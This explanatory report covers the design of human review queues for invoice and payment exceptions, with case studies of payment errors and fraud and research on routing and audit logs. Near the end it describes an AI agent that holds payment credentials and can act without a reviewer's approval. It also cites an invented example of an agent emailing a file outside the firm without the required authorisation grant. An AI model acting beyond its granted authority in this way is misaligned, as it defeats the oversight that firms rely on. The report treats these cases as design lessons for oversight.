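When fraud software proposes to block a customer's transfer, a button labelled "Reject" is ambiguous. It could mean rejecting the proposal, which lets the transfer through, or rejecting the transfer, which stops it. Sooner or later a reviewer will press it and get the opposite of what she intended. The remedy is again to name the outcome on the button, as in "Release transfer" or "Refuse transfer".

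Confusing a rejected proposal with a rejected invoice usually does slower damage. If a reviewer rejects a proposal because the software chose the wrong ledger account, the firm still owes the money. The item must stay open until someone makes a new proposal, or the supplier will go unpaid. Rejecting the invoice itself means the firm refuses the claim as it stands, and the supplier needs to know why. The EU regulation requires rejection when a payment request lacks the creditor's identity, the amount, the currency or the date, and the creditor must receive the reasons in writing within 30 days.

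### Waiting, returning, withdrawing and reopening

Reviewers often need more information before they can take any of the four actions. If the software has no state for a *request for information*, they will leave the item open, where it looks neglected, or reject it just to clear it. The state should record the question, the person who must answer and the effect on the payment deadline. Under the EU regulation, an officer who lacks supporting documents may suspend the deadline, telling the creditor why. If the officer does so on day 12 of 30, 18 days remain when the documents arrive. A private firm can suspend a deadline this way only if its contract or the law allows it.

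A reviewer who chooses *Return to sender* asks the supplier for a corrected invoice. The software should link the new version to the old one. Otherwise it may pay both, or flag the correction as a duplicate and send it back to the queue.

In a *withdrawal*, the supplier or the department that placed the order cancels the item. Nobody has found the proposal wrong, so counting withdrawals as rejections would make the software look less accurate than it is. The withdrawal must also cancel any scheduled payment.

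A reviewer can *reopen* an invoice when evidence arrives after a decision. The reviewer adds a new decision and leaves the old one in place. If the invoice has already been paid, the new task is to recover the payment or claim a credit.

### Silence and bulk approval

An unanswered request never counts as approval, because the approver may be ill or the message may have gone to an old address. If the system released payments after 48 hours without a response, a thief could send an invoice before a long weekend and be paid before anyone reviewed it. When the deadline passes, the item should stay on hold and move to a named deputy. Delay can also cause harm, for example when the payment is somebody's wages, so the deputy should be appointed in advance.

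Bulk approval is reasonable when one verified cause explains every item in the batch. If a warehouse's scanner fails, for example, 60 invoices may have no matching receipts. Once the warehouse has entered the missing deliveries, the software can run the match again and put the invoices that now pass into one batch for approval. An invoice with a second problem, such as a changed bank account, has to be left out of the batch.

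A shared exception code is not enough to justify approving exceptions as a group, because "quantity mismatch" can mean a late receipt, a short delivery or an attempt to overcharge. Small amounts are not enough either, since a fraudster can keep each invoice under a known limit. Before confirming a group approval, the reviewer should see the total value, the largest item and the number of different payees.

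### The evidence packet

Lonkar specifies in the most detail what a reviewer needs to judge a figure taken from a document. The packet contains the proposed value, the text exactly as printed, its position on the page and any rule that converted it. It also contains the row, column or party the figure belongs to, the confidence score and the results of consistency checks. For example, if software recorded a payroll payment as money coming in, a reviewer with this packet can tell whether the software missed the brackets around the number, misapplied the rule for negative amounts or used the wrong column. Lonkar has not tested the design on reviewers.

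These contents are enough to check a reading but not to decide a payment. For that, the reviewer also needs:

- the reason the item came to her;
- the checks that failed and any that never ran;
- records from outside the document, such as the order, the receipt and the supplier's payment history;
- earlier versions of the item and earlier decisions on it;
- the effect of each action she can take.

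The evidence against the proposal should appear near the top, because a reviewer with six minutes may not read to the end. The full documents can be one click away.

The packet can show the proposal first or withhold it until the reviewer has recorded her own view. Showing it first is faster and suits simple comparisons, such as checking a total against a scanned page. But a reviewer who sees the proposal first may look only for reasons to accept it, and her agreement is then weak evidence that it is right. Asking for her view first, which researchers have tested in trials, makes more sense for judgements such as whether an alert deserves investigation.

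A firm can withhold only part of the proposal and ask the reviewer to enter one important fact independently, such as the amount on the original instruction. The software then compares her entry with the proposal.

### An invoice with changed bank details

Suppose the printer-paper supplier sends another invoice, this time for $12,000, with a new bank account number. The rule for changed accounts stops it, and a reviewer opens the packet.

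| In the packet | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Pay $12,000 to the account on the invoice |
| Reason for referral | The account differs from the supplier record |
| Confidence | 99.9% that the software read the number correctly |
| Checks | Order, receipt and invoice agree, but nobody has verified the account's owner |
| History | 31 earlier payments, all to the old account |
| Contact | A phone number on file for three years |
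| Effect of approving | $12,000 leaves on Friday for an account the firm has never paid |

The software disables the approval button until someone logs a call. The reviewer marks the item as waiting for information and calls the phone number on file, not the one on the invoice. She asks the supplier's clerk to read out the company's account number. If she read out the new account number and asked for confirmation, a busy clerk might just say yes.

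The clerk gives the old account number. The supplier has not changed banks, but it did send an invoice for $12,000, so someone has altered a genuine invoice on its way. The reviewer escalates for suspected fraud, and the investigators search other suppliers' records and pending payments for the new account. She also rejects the proposal, but the firm still owes the $12,000 because it has received the paper.

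The supplier sends a clean copy of the invoice without using the compromised mailbox. The software links it to the altered version and reruns the checks, and the second reviewer approves it. A manager then authorises payment to the old account. If the clerk had confirmed the change of account, the first reviewer would have entered the new account in the supplier record. The second reviewer would then have had to approve that entry with the record of the call in front of him before anyone approved the invoice.

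The city of Baltimore sent about $1.5 million to the wrong account without phoning to verify a change of bank details, which city policy did not require at the time. According to CBS News, a fraudster gained access to a supplier's account on the city's vendor system and submitted several requests to change the bank details, along with fake voided cheques. Two accounts-payable employees eventually approved the change. The city paid $803,384 to the fraudster's account within days and another $721,237 about two weeks later. It learned of the fraud when the fraudster's bank raised the alarm. A second approver adds little protection against forged documents if she sees only evidence that the fraudster supplied.

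### Three approvals at Citibank

On August 11, 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent lenders almost $900 million of its own money after three people had approved the transaction. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the events in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), drawing on the findings of the trial judge, Jesse Furman.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their share for a new loan, and Revlon had decided to pay everyone the interest due so far. In Flexcube, the bank's loan software, the easiest way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff would direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest left the bank.

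The bank required a maker to enter the payment, a checker to verify it and a senior manager to approve it. The maker and checker worked for a contractor in India, and the manager worked in Delaware. Flexcube sent payments out of the bank unless staff suppressed them. Furman found that the bank's manual required staff to enter the wash account in three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal". All three men believed that the "principal" field was enough, so the maker filled in only that field and the other two noticed no error.

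Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without giving the amount. The team continued because some money was supposed to leave. The next day, Citibank discovered the error and asked for the principal back. Lenders that had received about $500 million refused. Furman ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, but the appeal court overturned that ruling in September 2022.

Three reviewers who each caught 80% of errors independently would together miss only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The Citibank reviewers shared a mistaken belief about the software, so their errors were not independent, and a fourth approver with the same belief would have approved the payment too.

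The three approvers needed to be told that about $900 million would go to outside lenders and nothing to the wash account. The intended interest was only about $8 million, so any of them would probably have stopped. The software would have had to simulate the payment to tell them this, because a summary copied from the form would have named the wash account and confirmed the mistake. Citibank could also have compared the outgoing total with the money Revlon had sent that afternoon, which covered only the interest. That check would have worked whatever the approvers believed about the fields.

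### The $81 trillion credit

A later error at the same banking group began with an ordinary exception. In mid-March 2024, sanctions screening stopped four payments totalling $280 for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Staff soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in the system (*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, Irish Times, 2025, syndicated from the Financial Times).

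Citigroup's technology team told a payments employee to enter the payments by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second employee checked the entry and also missed the error, and the bank posted a credit of $81 trillion. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes later, and the bank reversed the entry within hours. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its controls would have prevented any from leaving. An internal report counted ten errors of $1 billion or more that year in which the bank processed the wrong amount but could recover the money.

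The sanctions reviewer's decision was apparently sound. The error came afterwards, when the payments left their normal route and someone retyped them. Retyping an amount is an edit, even if nobody means to change anything, so the software should have compared the new figure with the $280 in the original instruction. The checker could also have typed the amount from that instruction without seeing the first entry, and the mismatch would have revealed the error.

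Either comparison, or a simple upper limit, would have exposed the error without relying on someone to count zeros. Citigroup responded by stressing its efforts to eliminate manual processes. But as long as payments can get stuck, staff will need a way to enter them by hand, and the backup screen needs at least the same checks as the normal route.

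## Staffing the queue and ordering the work

### From an exception rate to a waiting time

A manager can use the exception rate to work out how many hours of review are needed. In the invented operation, two reviewers each spend six hours a day on the queue for 21 working days a month, which gives 252 available hours. A 15% exception rate creates 1,500 reviews a month, which take 150 hours, or 60% of the time available. Each additional percentage point adds 100 reviews and ten hours, so the team would need 184 hours at the 18.4% average in Bartolini's survey.

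The 150 hours do not include second reviews of edited items or calls to confirm changed bank accounts, so a firm should calculate its average review time from its own logs and include both.

Even at 60%, an item sometimes arrives while both reviewers are busy. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait before a review starts. For two reviewers who share one queue it is

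W = s·ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the available hours that the reviews use.

| Items a month | Hours needed | Share of hours used | Average wait | Items that wait over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 60% | 3 minutes | 1% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 79% | 10 minutes | 9% |
| 2,250 | 225 | 89% | 24 minutes | 29% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 99% | Over 6 working hours | 91% |

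Going from 1,500 to 2,000 items adds seven minutes to the average wait, and going from 2,000 to 2,500 adds six hours, because the reviewers then have almost no idle time to catch up after a busy spell. Above 2,520 items, the work takes more hours than the reviewers have, and the backlog grows every month. Idle time keeps the wait short, though a manager who sees reviewers idle for 40% of the day may conclude that the team is too large. At 2,500 items, a third reviewer would cut the average wait to under three minutes and cost $6,300 a month at the operation's rate of $50 an hour.

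Sharing one queue also shortens the average wait, because neither reviewer sits idle while items wait for the other. If each reviewer had a separate queue with half the items, the average wait at 1,500 items would be nearly nine minutes.

### How month-end breaks the formula

The formula assumes that items arrive independently and at a steady average rate, that both reviewers work at the same speed, and that neither is ever away. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which 37% of reviews take longer than the average and 5% take more than three times the average. If every review took exactly six minutes, the wait would be about half as long. The result is also a long-run average. When reviewers are busy 99% of the time, the average wait would take many months to settle around six hours, so waits in any one month could be much shorter or longer.

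Of the formula's assumptions, the steady arrival rate fails worst in finance. Suppose that 600 of the month's 1,500 exceptions arrive in the last three working days, at 200 a day. Two reviewers can handle 120 a day, so the backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches 240. If they take items in order, an item that arrives at the end of the third day waits two working days. The other 900 arrive at 50 a day, so the reviewers can clear only 70 a day from the backlog and need more than three days of the new month to finish it. Over the whole month they still use only 60% of their hours, and the formula still gives a wait of three minutes. A firm should therefore plan by the day, or by the hour for payments, and use the formula only within periods of roughly constant arrivals.

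### Which item to review first

Reviewers should order the queue by what happens to each item while it waits. Invoice software holds an exception until someone approves or rejects it. If reviewers eventually get to every item and are equally careful throughout, they catch the same errors in any order, so reviewing the riskiest invoices first prevents no extra loss. The order changes only the cost of delay, such as late fees, missed discounts and suppliers who stop delivering. Those costs come mostly from delaying valid invoices, so deadlines are a better guide than risk.

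When suspicious payments will leave in 30 minutes unless somebody stops them, reviewers should start with the alerts where each minute of review protects the most money. Suppose one alert has a 20% chance of being fraud, with $1,000 at stake, and takes five minutes to review. Its expected loss is $200, or $40 per minute of review. Another has a 5% chance of being fraud, with $10,000 at stake, and takes 25 minutes. Its expected loss is higher, at $500, but works out to only $20 per minute. If several alerts like the first are waiting, a reviewer should review them before the second.

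| Order | Where it works | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Similar items with no hard deadlines | A payroll waits behind stationery |
| Expected loss per minute | Items that go through unless someone acts | Small items may never reach the front, and the order is only as good as the risk scores |
| Earliest deadline | Items on hold with different due dates | Under overload, reviewers keep opening items that are already nearly late |
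| Oldest first, counted from receipt | Items that leave the queue and come back | Takes no account of value or urgency |

Many queues will need a mixture of ordering rules. An invoice team might first review anything due before the next working day, then take the rest in order of expected cost of delay. The software should assign each reviewer the next item, because reviewers who can choose may leave the awkward ones for somebody else.

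### Ageing limits, timers and absence

Any order based on value can leave a $40 discrepancy at the bottom of the queue for months while larger items keep arriving. An *ageing limit* prevents this by moving an item to the front after a fixed wait, say five working days. The clock should start when the firm receives the invoice and keep running while the item is out for an edit or a second approval. Otherwise an item that has gone back and forth for three weeks looks new. If many items reach the limit at once, they fill the front of the queue, which is then worked first come, first served again. Lengthening the limit would hide the shortage of reviewer hours that causes this.

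An *escalation timer* moves an item to somebody else when the person responsible hasn't acted. The firm can set it by counting back from the deadline. Suppose an invoice must be ready for a payment run at noon on Friday. If the manager gets one working day to approve it and the deputy gets half a day after that, the reviewer must escalate the invoice by the end of Wednesday.

When a reviewer is away, the lack of a second person to approve items causes more trouble than the extra volume. If one of the two reviewers takes an ordinary week off, the other can handle 60 of the 71 items that arrive each day, so the backlog by Friday is only about 57. But the remaining reviewer will also have edited about 30 items that nobody else can approve. If the absence falls on the three peak days, the backlog reaches 420 items, which is seven days' work for one person. The firm therefore needs a trained third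 person with approval rights, who should do a few reviews every month to stay in practice.

When reviewers are away, letting the software decide their cases is a poor substitute. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that a model that learns to specialise in the cases it keeps is not trained to get the others right, so it does badly on them when no one is there to review them.

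### Which reviewer gets which item

Reviewers differ in skill, but a firm cannot always send each item to the reviewer most likely to get it right. If one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, she would get every item and not have time to review them all. Leitão and colleagues argue that she should get only the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to make mistakes.

A small invented example shows why the items have to be assigned together. Each reviewer has time for one item.

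| Chance of a correct decision | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewer | 98% | 95% |
| Junior reviewer | 95% | 60% |

If the easy item arrives first and goes to the better reviewer, the hard one goes to the junior, and the two reviewers together make 1.58 correct decisions on average. Swapping the items raises the average to 1.90.

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built *FiFAR*, a public dataset for testing such methods. It uses a million artificial bank-account applications, some of them fraudulent, generated from anonymised real ones. There are hardly any real records of many analysts judging the same cases, so they also simulated 50 analysts. A formula sets each analyst's chance of error from the details of the application and, for many analysts, the software's score. Some analysts rely heavily on that score, some use few details,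 and some are more likely to reject older applicants wrongly. A table of capacities limits how many cases each analyst can take from each batch, and in some tests half the analysts are absent.

The simplest method did best in the main tests. It let the software decline the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until their capacity ran out, and accepted the rest. Its loss, a weighted count of missed frauds and wrongly declined applicants, was between 746 and 768, compared with 918 for the software alone. Two methods that tried to predict each analyst's errors had losses between 765 and 790. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds for good predictions. Assigning the whole batch together beat random assignment when all the analysts relied heavily on the software's score, which made them easier to predict.

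A later method called DeCCaF had more success. As Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe it, one model estimates the chance that each case is fraud, and another estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. The second model needs only one past decision per case, which is what a working queue produces. A solver then picks the set of assignments that maximises

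Σᵢ Σₐ P(correct | case i, decision-maker a) · Aᵢₐ

where Aᵢₐ is 1 if decision-maker a, who may be an analyst or the software, gets case i, and 0 otherwise. Each case must go to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst j must receive exactly Hⱼ cases from the batch. A firm could make Hⱼ a maximum instead. To allow for unequal costs, the models give expensive mistakes more weight in training.

The test used nine synthetic analysts and six combinations of alert volume and error costs. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better than random assignment and a rival method in five of the six combinations, and the result was inconclusive in the other. By the published averages, its costs were between 1% and 19% below those of random assignment. That is the relevant comparison for a firm that now gives each item to whoever is free.

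Nobody knows whether real analysts' mistakes are as predictable as these. In the two combinations where false alarms cost least, the model's ranking of who would be right was worse than chance, even with about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. A reviewer in the invented operation would need almost four months to make that many decisions, and the firm would learn the true answer for only some of them. Reserving items for one of two reviewers also brings back the longer waits of separate queues. A small team probably gains more from a few simple rules, such as sending foreign tax questions to the person trained in them.

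Assigning cases by skill can distort performance appraisals, because the best analyst gets the hardest cases and her error rate rises. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases, which makes their error rates comparable and provides fresh data for the model.

### When the queue overflows

A firm with more exceptions than its reviewers have time for can hold the items, add staff or send fewer items to review. Holding is the safest choice for invoices that aren't due for weeks, and it does no harm until deadlines start to pass. Extra staff help if they are already trained and did not prepare the items they review. In the month-end example, one borrowed reviewer on the three peak days would cut the final backlog from 240 items to 60. An extra hour a day from both regular reviewers would add 420 reviews a month.

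A firm can narrow the intake by raising the risk threshold for review, and it can calculate what this costs. Suppose the reviewers' next six minutes could prevent a $20 loss elsewhere in the queue. Spending them on another case then costs the firm $20, and under the cost rule the threshold for a $400 loss rises from 1.7% to 6.4%. The higher threshold makes sense for an afternoon, but it is hard to defend for a year if six minutes of review prevent $20 of losses and cost $5 in wages. In that case, the firm should hire more reviewers.

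Banks can hold instant payments only briefly. Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, settles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, and a bank cannot reverse one after it settles. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system using the central bank's published statistics. In the simulation, analysts review alerts in order of arrival, and a transfer goes through if nobody has made a decision on it by the end of the hold.

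Under a fixed routing rule, 52% of alerts expired without a decision when the analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, compared with 2% when the same number of hours followed the daily pattern of arrivals. The share of victims' money lost fell from 27% to 12%.

Zeimarani and colleagues also compared two ways of routing as the team shrank. The fixed rule sends transfers above one risk score to an analyst and blocks those above a higher score without review. The queue-aware rule raises the score needed for review as the queue gets longer, and it never blocks a transfer on its score alone. With no intervention, victims lose 78% of the money.

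| Analysts | Fixed rule: alerts expired | Fixed rule: money lost | Queue-aware rule: alerts expired | Queue-aware rule: money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% | 1% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 12% | 32% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule does better than the queue-aware rule because it automatically blocks the most suspicious transfers without using anyone's time. That advantage disappears as the team shrinks. With four analysts, the queue-aware rule at first appeared to do better, but in ten further runs the difference could be due to chance. With three analysts, the two rules performed equally well over twenty runs.

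The fixed rule produces enough alerts to occupy about five analysts, so four should be able to decide roughly 80% of them. In the simulation, four analysts decided 41%. This is probably because they worked in order of arrival, which in an overloaded queue means they keep opening alerts that have almost run out of time. The study did not test another order.

These results depend on assumptions about the analysts. Zeimarani and colleagues had no public data on review times or accuracy, so they assumed that a review takes a median of six minutes, that analysts catch 50% to 85% of fraud depending on its type, and that they wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate transfers. If reviews took twice as long, six analysts would do roughly the work of three. The simulation keeps accuracy constant as the load rises, but real reviewers may become less accurate. Zeimarani and colleagues acknowledge that their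 loss estimates are probably too low, and the routing rule applies to every bank at once. The effect of matching shifts to arrivals is easier to trust than any particular figure, and a firm can check it against its own arrival times.

### Automating more as the queue grows

*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a system that adjusts its use of automation to the backlog. Tasks of several types arrive one at a time. For each one, the system decides whether to pay for an attempt by a chatbot, and tasks that the chatbot does not resolve join a queue for a single human agent. The system estimates as it goes how often the chatbot resolves each type of task and how fast the agent works on it.

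The system tries the chatbot when

weight × backlog × chatbot's estimated success rate ≥ V

where the weight is the cost of leaving a task of that type unfinished, the backlog counts waiting tasks of that type, and V sets how long the queue must get before automation is worth paying for. The agent works on the type with the largest product of weight, backlog and service rate. Suppose a reviewer has 40 quantity mismatches (weight 1, ten an hour) and eight held payrolls (weight 10, six an hour). The products are 400 and 480, so she starts with the payrolls. After two of them, their product falls to 360 and she switches to the mismatches. A neglected type grows until its turn comes, which does some of the work of an ageing limit, but the rule takes no account of individual deadlines.

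Montanari and colleagues prove that the average extra cost per task of having to learn the rates shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate. The proof assumes that the agent could keep up, with some time to spare, if the chatbot attempted every task. Reordering the work cannot make up for too little agent time. In simulations with invented data, the policy did better than always or never using the chatbot.

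The model leaves out the main risk in finance, which is undetected errors. In the model, every chatbot failure is detected and the task goes to a person, but invoice software that approves a wrong invoice usually gives no sign of failure. A finance department that automated more whenever its queue grew would see the backlog fall at once but might not discover the added errors for months.

### U.S. Bank's capped alerts

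The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleged in its *Complaint* (2018), filed for the US Treasury, that U.S. Bank limited its money-laundering alerts for years to fit the size of its team. The bank, then the fifth-largest in the United States, had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators. According to the complaint, software scored customers and accounts each month for unusual activity. On the software vendor's recommendation, the bank set one of its main monitoring tools to produce a fixed number of alerts, so an account with a high score could raise no alert because other accounts scored higher. Another rule suppressed some new alerts on any account that had raised one in the past 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a suspicious activity report.

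The bank had evidence that the limits were wrong. Its staff regularly investigated a sample of transactions that fell just outside them, a check known as below-threshold testing. According to the same office's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the tests regularly found that more than 25% of the sampled transactions, and sometimes as many as 80%, should be reported to the authorities. Compliance staff repeatedly asked for more people and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests instead. Officials also hid the limits from the bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and one employee kept references to staffing limits out of the minutes of a meeting.

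The bank later re-examined the six months before it began to fix the system and found 24,179 additional alerts, which led to 2,121 reports. Assuming each alert took an hour to review, the bank would have needed about 32 more investigators, each working 126 hours a month, to handle them during those six months. That would have doubled the team. At $50 an hour, the work would have cost about $1.2 million.

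In February 2018 the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $528 million, and prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for two years. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) required another $70 million. U.S. Bancorp (2018) put the total for all agencies at $613 million. The penalties also covered other failures, including a late report on a customer who ran an illegal lending business, so the cost of the alert limits alone is unknown.

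In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the limits made the system inadequate, and staff memos described the team as "stretched dangerously thin". The OCC had also warned the bank more than once about limits based on staff numbers. According to FinCEN, the bank had too few people to review even the reduced number of alerts.

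### When capacity may set a threshold

PixSim's queue-aware rule also reduces the number of alerts reviewed when analysts are scarce, but this hardly seems like misconduct, because the rule raises the threshold only while the queue is long and lowers it afterwards. U.S. Bank kept its limits for at least five years, which was long enough to hire and train as many investigators as it needed, so its staffing level was a choice. A limit on the number of alerts also stays the same when risk changes, so if twice as many customers begin to launder money, the bank investigates no more of them than before.

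The right threshold for review also depends on who bears the loss. A company that stops reviewing $40 invoice discrepancies risks its own money and may reasonably decide that the saving is worth it. When a bank fails to report money laundering, most of the harm falls on other people, so the bank's own costs are a poor guide to the threshold. The federal examination manual quoted in the *Complaint* tells banks to provide staff and money that match their risks. A bank should choose its threshold based on the risk, then provide enough staff to review the exceptions that result.

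A firm can still raise a threshold during a genuine overload if the law does not require the reviews. It should record the reason, who approved the change and when it will end. Items that a fixed rule stops, such as changed bank accounts and possible sanctions matches, should stay in the queue. The firm should also keep checking a random sample of the items it no longer reviews, since even a small sample can expose a large problem. If 25% of the skipped items deserve action, a random sample of 20 has about a 0.3% chance of including none that do.

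## Recording who decided what

A decision record should let someone who was not there establish what the software proposed, what the reviewer saw and did, and which payment followed. These facts usually sit in separate systems, with the confidence score in the model's log, the failed check in the rules engine, the reviewer's name on the approval screen and the payment at the bank. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) compared more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions, found none that covers every layer, and proposed a single record for each decision. The version below adapts that idea to an exception queue.

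| Field | What it holds | What it settles later |
|---|---|---|
| Item and version | Invoice number, version number, fingerprint of the file | Which version the reviewer decided |
| Machine proposal | Every proposed value, with its confidence score | Whether the software or a person introduced an error |
| Software versions | Model, prompt, settings and rules in force | Why a second run gives a different answer |
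| Trigger | The rule or score that sent the item to review | Whether the routing worked |
| Evidence shown | A fixed copy of the evidence packet | What the reviewer could have known |
| Reviewer | Individual account, role and approval limit that day | Whether she had the authority |
| Action and reason code | What she did, a standard code and a short note | Why she did it |
| Times | When she opened the item and when she decided, by the server's clock | Whether approval came before payment |
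| Result | Posted, paid, returned or closed | How the item ended |
| Transaction link | Payment number and the bank's confirmation | Whether the approved payment is the one that left |

An auditor who runs a disputed invoice through the software again may get a different reading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that she cannot tell whether chance, a new model or a changed input caused the difference unless the record identifies the version and settings. The record must also include the original output, because the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit.

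The record must include a copy of the evidence, because a link to a purchase order opens the current version, which may have changed since the decision. Even a full record cannot show why a language model produced its answer. Solozobov's record of a model's decision therefore covers the model's inputs, its output and the authority it worked under. If an agent also writes an explanation, the record should label it as agent output.

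Solozobov's format requires a name and a reason whenever a person makes a decision outright or overrides the software. But a firm could record an unchanged approval as the model's own decision, with no override, and the format would accept it without a name. More than 90% of reviews in the invented operation leave the proposal unchanged, so a queue should also require the reviewer's name on approvals.

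The format also has a lightweight level that drops the model's identity and confidence score to save space, which may suit a system that makes a great many decisions. A department with 10,000 invoices a month can store both, and it needs them to check the model's calibration on the invoices nobody reviewed.

### What each action adds

When a reviewer edits a field, the record needs the old value, the new value and the evidence for the new one. If the new value overwrites the old, the software will appear to have read the page correctly, and its measured accuracy will rise with every correction.

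The record of an escalation needs to include the sender, the recipient, the reason, the time it was sent and the time the recipient accepted it. The item should stay on the sender's list until the recipient accepts it, because otherwise each can believe the other has it.

The record of a rejection must show whether the reviewer rejected the proposal or the transaction, and must link to what followed. The record of an approval must identify the exact version approved. For an item approved in bulk, it must also include the batch number and the cause that the items shared.

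Sometimes a firm learns a relevant fact months after the decision, for instance when a stock count shows that a delivery was short. Solozobov's rule is to leave the finished record unchanged and add a new one that refers to it. An investigator can then separate what the reviewer knew from what the firm learned afterwards.

### People, agents, rules and service accounts

An entry such as "posted by AP_SERVICE" names a *service account*, a login that one program uses to access another. The entry shows which account posted the invoice but not who or what decided to post it.

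| Actor | What it does in the queue | What the record should identify |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Reviews, edits, approves | Individual account, role and limit |
| AI agent | Chooses steps, gathers evidence, proposes | Agent, model and prompt versions, each tool call with its details, and whom the agent acted for |
| Fixed rule | Routes or blocks items by a set test | Rule number and version, and the values it tested |
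| Service account | Carries out an instruction | The account, and the decision it carried out |

A draft standard from the IETF (2026), which sets technical standards for the internet, requires audit logs to identify the agent and, separately, any person or system it acted for. Logs must also record the action requested and whether it was allowed. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that these minimum requirements leave out the details that determine an action's effect. A log that met them could show that an agent had permission to use a payment tool without giving the amount or the account.

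Agents can also hand work to other agents. Suppose a manager asks an assistant agent to clear a backlog, the assistant passes 40 invoices to a matching agent, and that agent calls the payment service. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would include the whole chain in each record, because a record that named only the matching agent would not show that the request came from the manager.

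The order of events matters too. If an agent searches the sanctions list and then corrects the supplier's name, each entry looks fine alone, and only the sequence shows that nobody searched for the corrected name. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore focuses on preserving the ordered chain of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents the job of keeping their logs consistent. A finance department that connects one vendor's reading agent to another vendor's payment agent may have that job itself.

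### One complete record: an edited and escalated invoice

Suppose a supplier bills the invented operation for 60 chairs at $310 each, $18,600 in all, and the software misreads the total as $1,860.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Invoice 88213, version 1, file fingerprint 5c1e…, due November 27 |
| Machine proposal | Pay $1,860.00 to the supplier's account on file; confidence in the total 91% |
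| Software versions | Reading model 4.2, prompt 17, rule set 31 |
| Trigger | Rule A-02: the lines add up to $18,600.00, not $1,860.00 |
| Evidence shown | Packet 5521: scanned page, order, receipt for 60 chairs, results of all checks |
| Result | Paid in full |
| Transaction link | Payment P-40417, bank confirmation on file |

The rest of the record is a list of events.

| Time | Actor | Event |
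|---|---|---|
| Tue 09:14 | Reading agent, for the accounts-payable team | Proposed payment of $1,860.00 |
| Tue 09:14 | Rule A-02, version 5 | Sent version 1 to the queue |
| Tue 10:02 | Reviewer R-07, limit $10,000 | Opened version 1 |
| Tue 10:07 | Reviewer R-07 | Edited the total from $1,860.00 to $18,600.00; code MISREAD; evidence: printed total and line items; created version 2 |
| Tue 10:07 | Rule set 31 | Reran every check on version 2; all passed, but the amount requires a manager |
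| Tue 10:09 | Reviewer R-07 | Escalated to manager M-02; code AUTHORITY; recommended approval |
| Tue 13:30 | Manager M-02, limit $50,000 | Accepted the escalation and opened version 2 |
| Tue 13:36 | Manager M-02 | Approved version 2; code VERIFIED; order, receipt and invoice agree |
| Thu 15:00 | Treasury officer T-01, limit $100,000 | Authorised payment of $18,600.00 to the account on file |
| Thu 15:01 | Service account PAY-1 | Sent payment P-40417 on T-01's authorisation |
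| Fri 09:20 | The bank | Confirmed payment of $18,600.00 |

R-07 could not have approved her own edit at any amount, and the corrected total was also above her limit. She and the manager spent a total of 13 minutes on the invoice, but more than three hours passed before the manager accepted it. If the record did not include the time of acceptance, the firm might attribute that delay to slow reviewing.

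### Why a log entry does not authorise a payment

If somebody changes the bank account on the chair invoice at 14:00, after the manager's approval, the entry for 13:36 is still accurate, because she did approve the invoice. But a payment program that checks only for the word "approved" will pay the new account.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guarded Commits* that a log cannot serve as permission because an entry recording that somebody approved an action does not identify the version, policy or sequence of steps that the approval covered. They add that agents have separated approving from acting. When a person clicked the button that carried out an action, her own login authorized it. Now an agent may hold the payment login while the reviewer works on another screen, so it can pay whether or not she approves.

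Under the IETF draft, an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient. The confirmation must be tied to a permission, called a grant, that a separate authorisation server issues. In Zhao's invented example, an agent emails a file to an outside address after a user confirms in a chat window. The firm's policy requires a grant that names the recipient and the file, but the server's complete log contains no such grant. The email therefore broke the policy, even though the agent's log shows a confirmation under the user's account.

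### Guarded Commits

In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, software checks an approval before it carries out an irreversible action. Their main example is a code change that an agent wrote and a reviewer must approve. The same design could be applied to a payment.

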